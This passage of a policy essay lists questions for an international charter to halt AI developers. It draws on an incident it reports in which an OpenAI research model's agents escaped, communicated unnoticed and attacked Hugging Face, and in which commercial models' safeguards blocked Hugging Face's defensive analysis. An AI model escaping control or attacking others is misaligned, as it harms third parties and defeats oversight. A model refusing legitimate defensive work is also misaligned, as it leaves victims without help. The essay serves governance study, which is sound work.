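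A short first halt would limit the damage from mistakes. If reviewers could clear OpenAI in two days instead of 10, the association's most disruptive version would halt work for 10 developer-days rather than 50. But reviewers could also clear a guilty developer because the records they saw were incomplete. The body should be able to stop the developer again as soon as new evidence appears, without restarting the procedure.

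### Questions to put to a draft charter

1. Must a developer report an escape that has not hurt anyone outside the company? OpenAI dealt with the incident of 5 July internally and resumed its tests two days later.
2. Who has to collect what the developer's different teams know? One team had seen the agents' messages in May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not understand their importance.
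3. Can a victim start the procedure? In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that it had told law enforcement and did not know which model was behind the attack. Its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, but the two companies only matched their evidence on 20 July. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.
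4. Does the charter cover tests, and models that will never go on sale? The model mainly responsible was a research prototype, so a rule that applied only to training runs or new releases would have missed it.
5. Who can order a halt on the same day, and who can do it if that person refuses? The annual council had to wait until 2027, and the national regulator could protect its own developer by doing nothing.
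6. Can the developer find every copy of the model? OpenAI shut down another version four days after it had stopped the main one.
7. What must keep running during a halt? Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. It used an open-weight model on its own computers instead. A stop order that covered every similar model could leave the next victim without one.
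8. How soon can the home government block the order? An immediate American veto made the two-power council useless, and a veto after 30 days would still have come before OpenAI had finished preparing its largest run.
9. Who warns the other developers, and what must they do? Meta and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents after OpenAI did, but making all five developers stop over a false alarm would have cost 50 developer-days.
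10. Who checks the repairs before work resumes, and by what date? METR did not examine them, the annual council could have taken a year to lift its own order, and China could have blocked a new run indefinitely.
11. Who pays the reviewers, and who can change their report? METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover and could remove confidential information from the report, though METR could tell readers if it thought something important was missing. METR stands by its findings, but it admits that it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. A new body could have the same problem, since the WAICO agreement, for example, lets the organisation accept money from companies if its Council approves.
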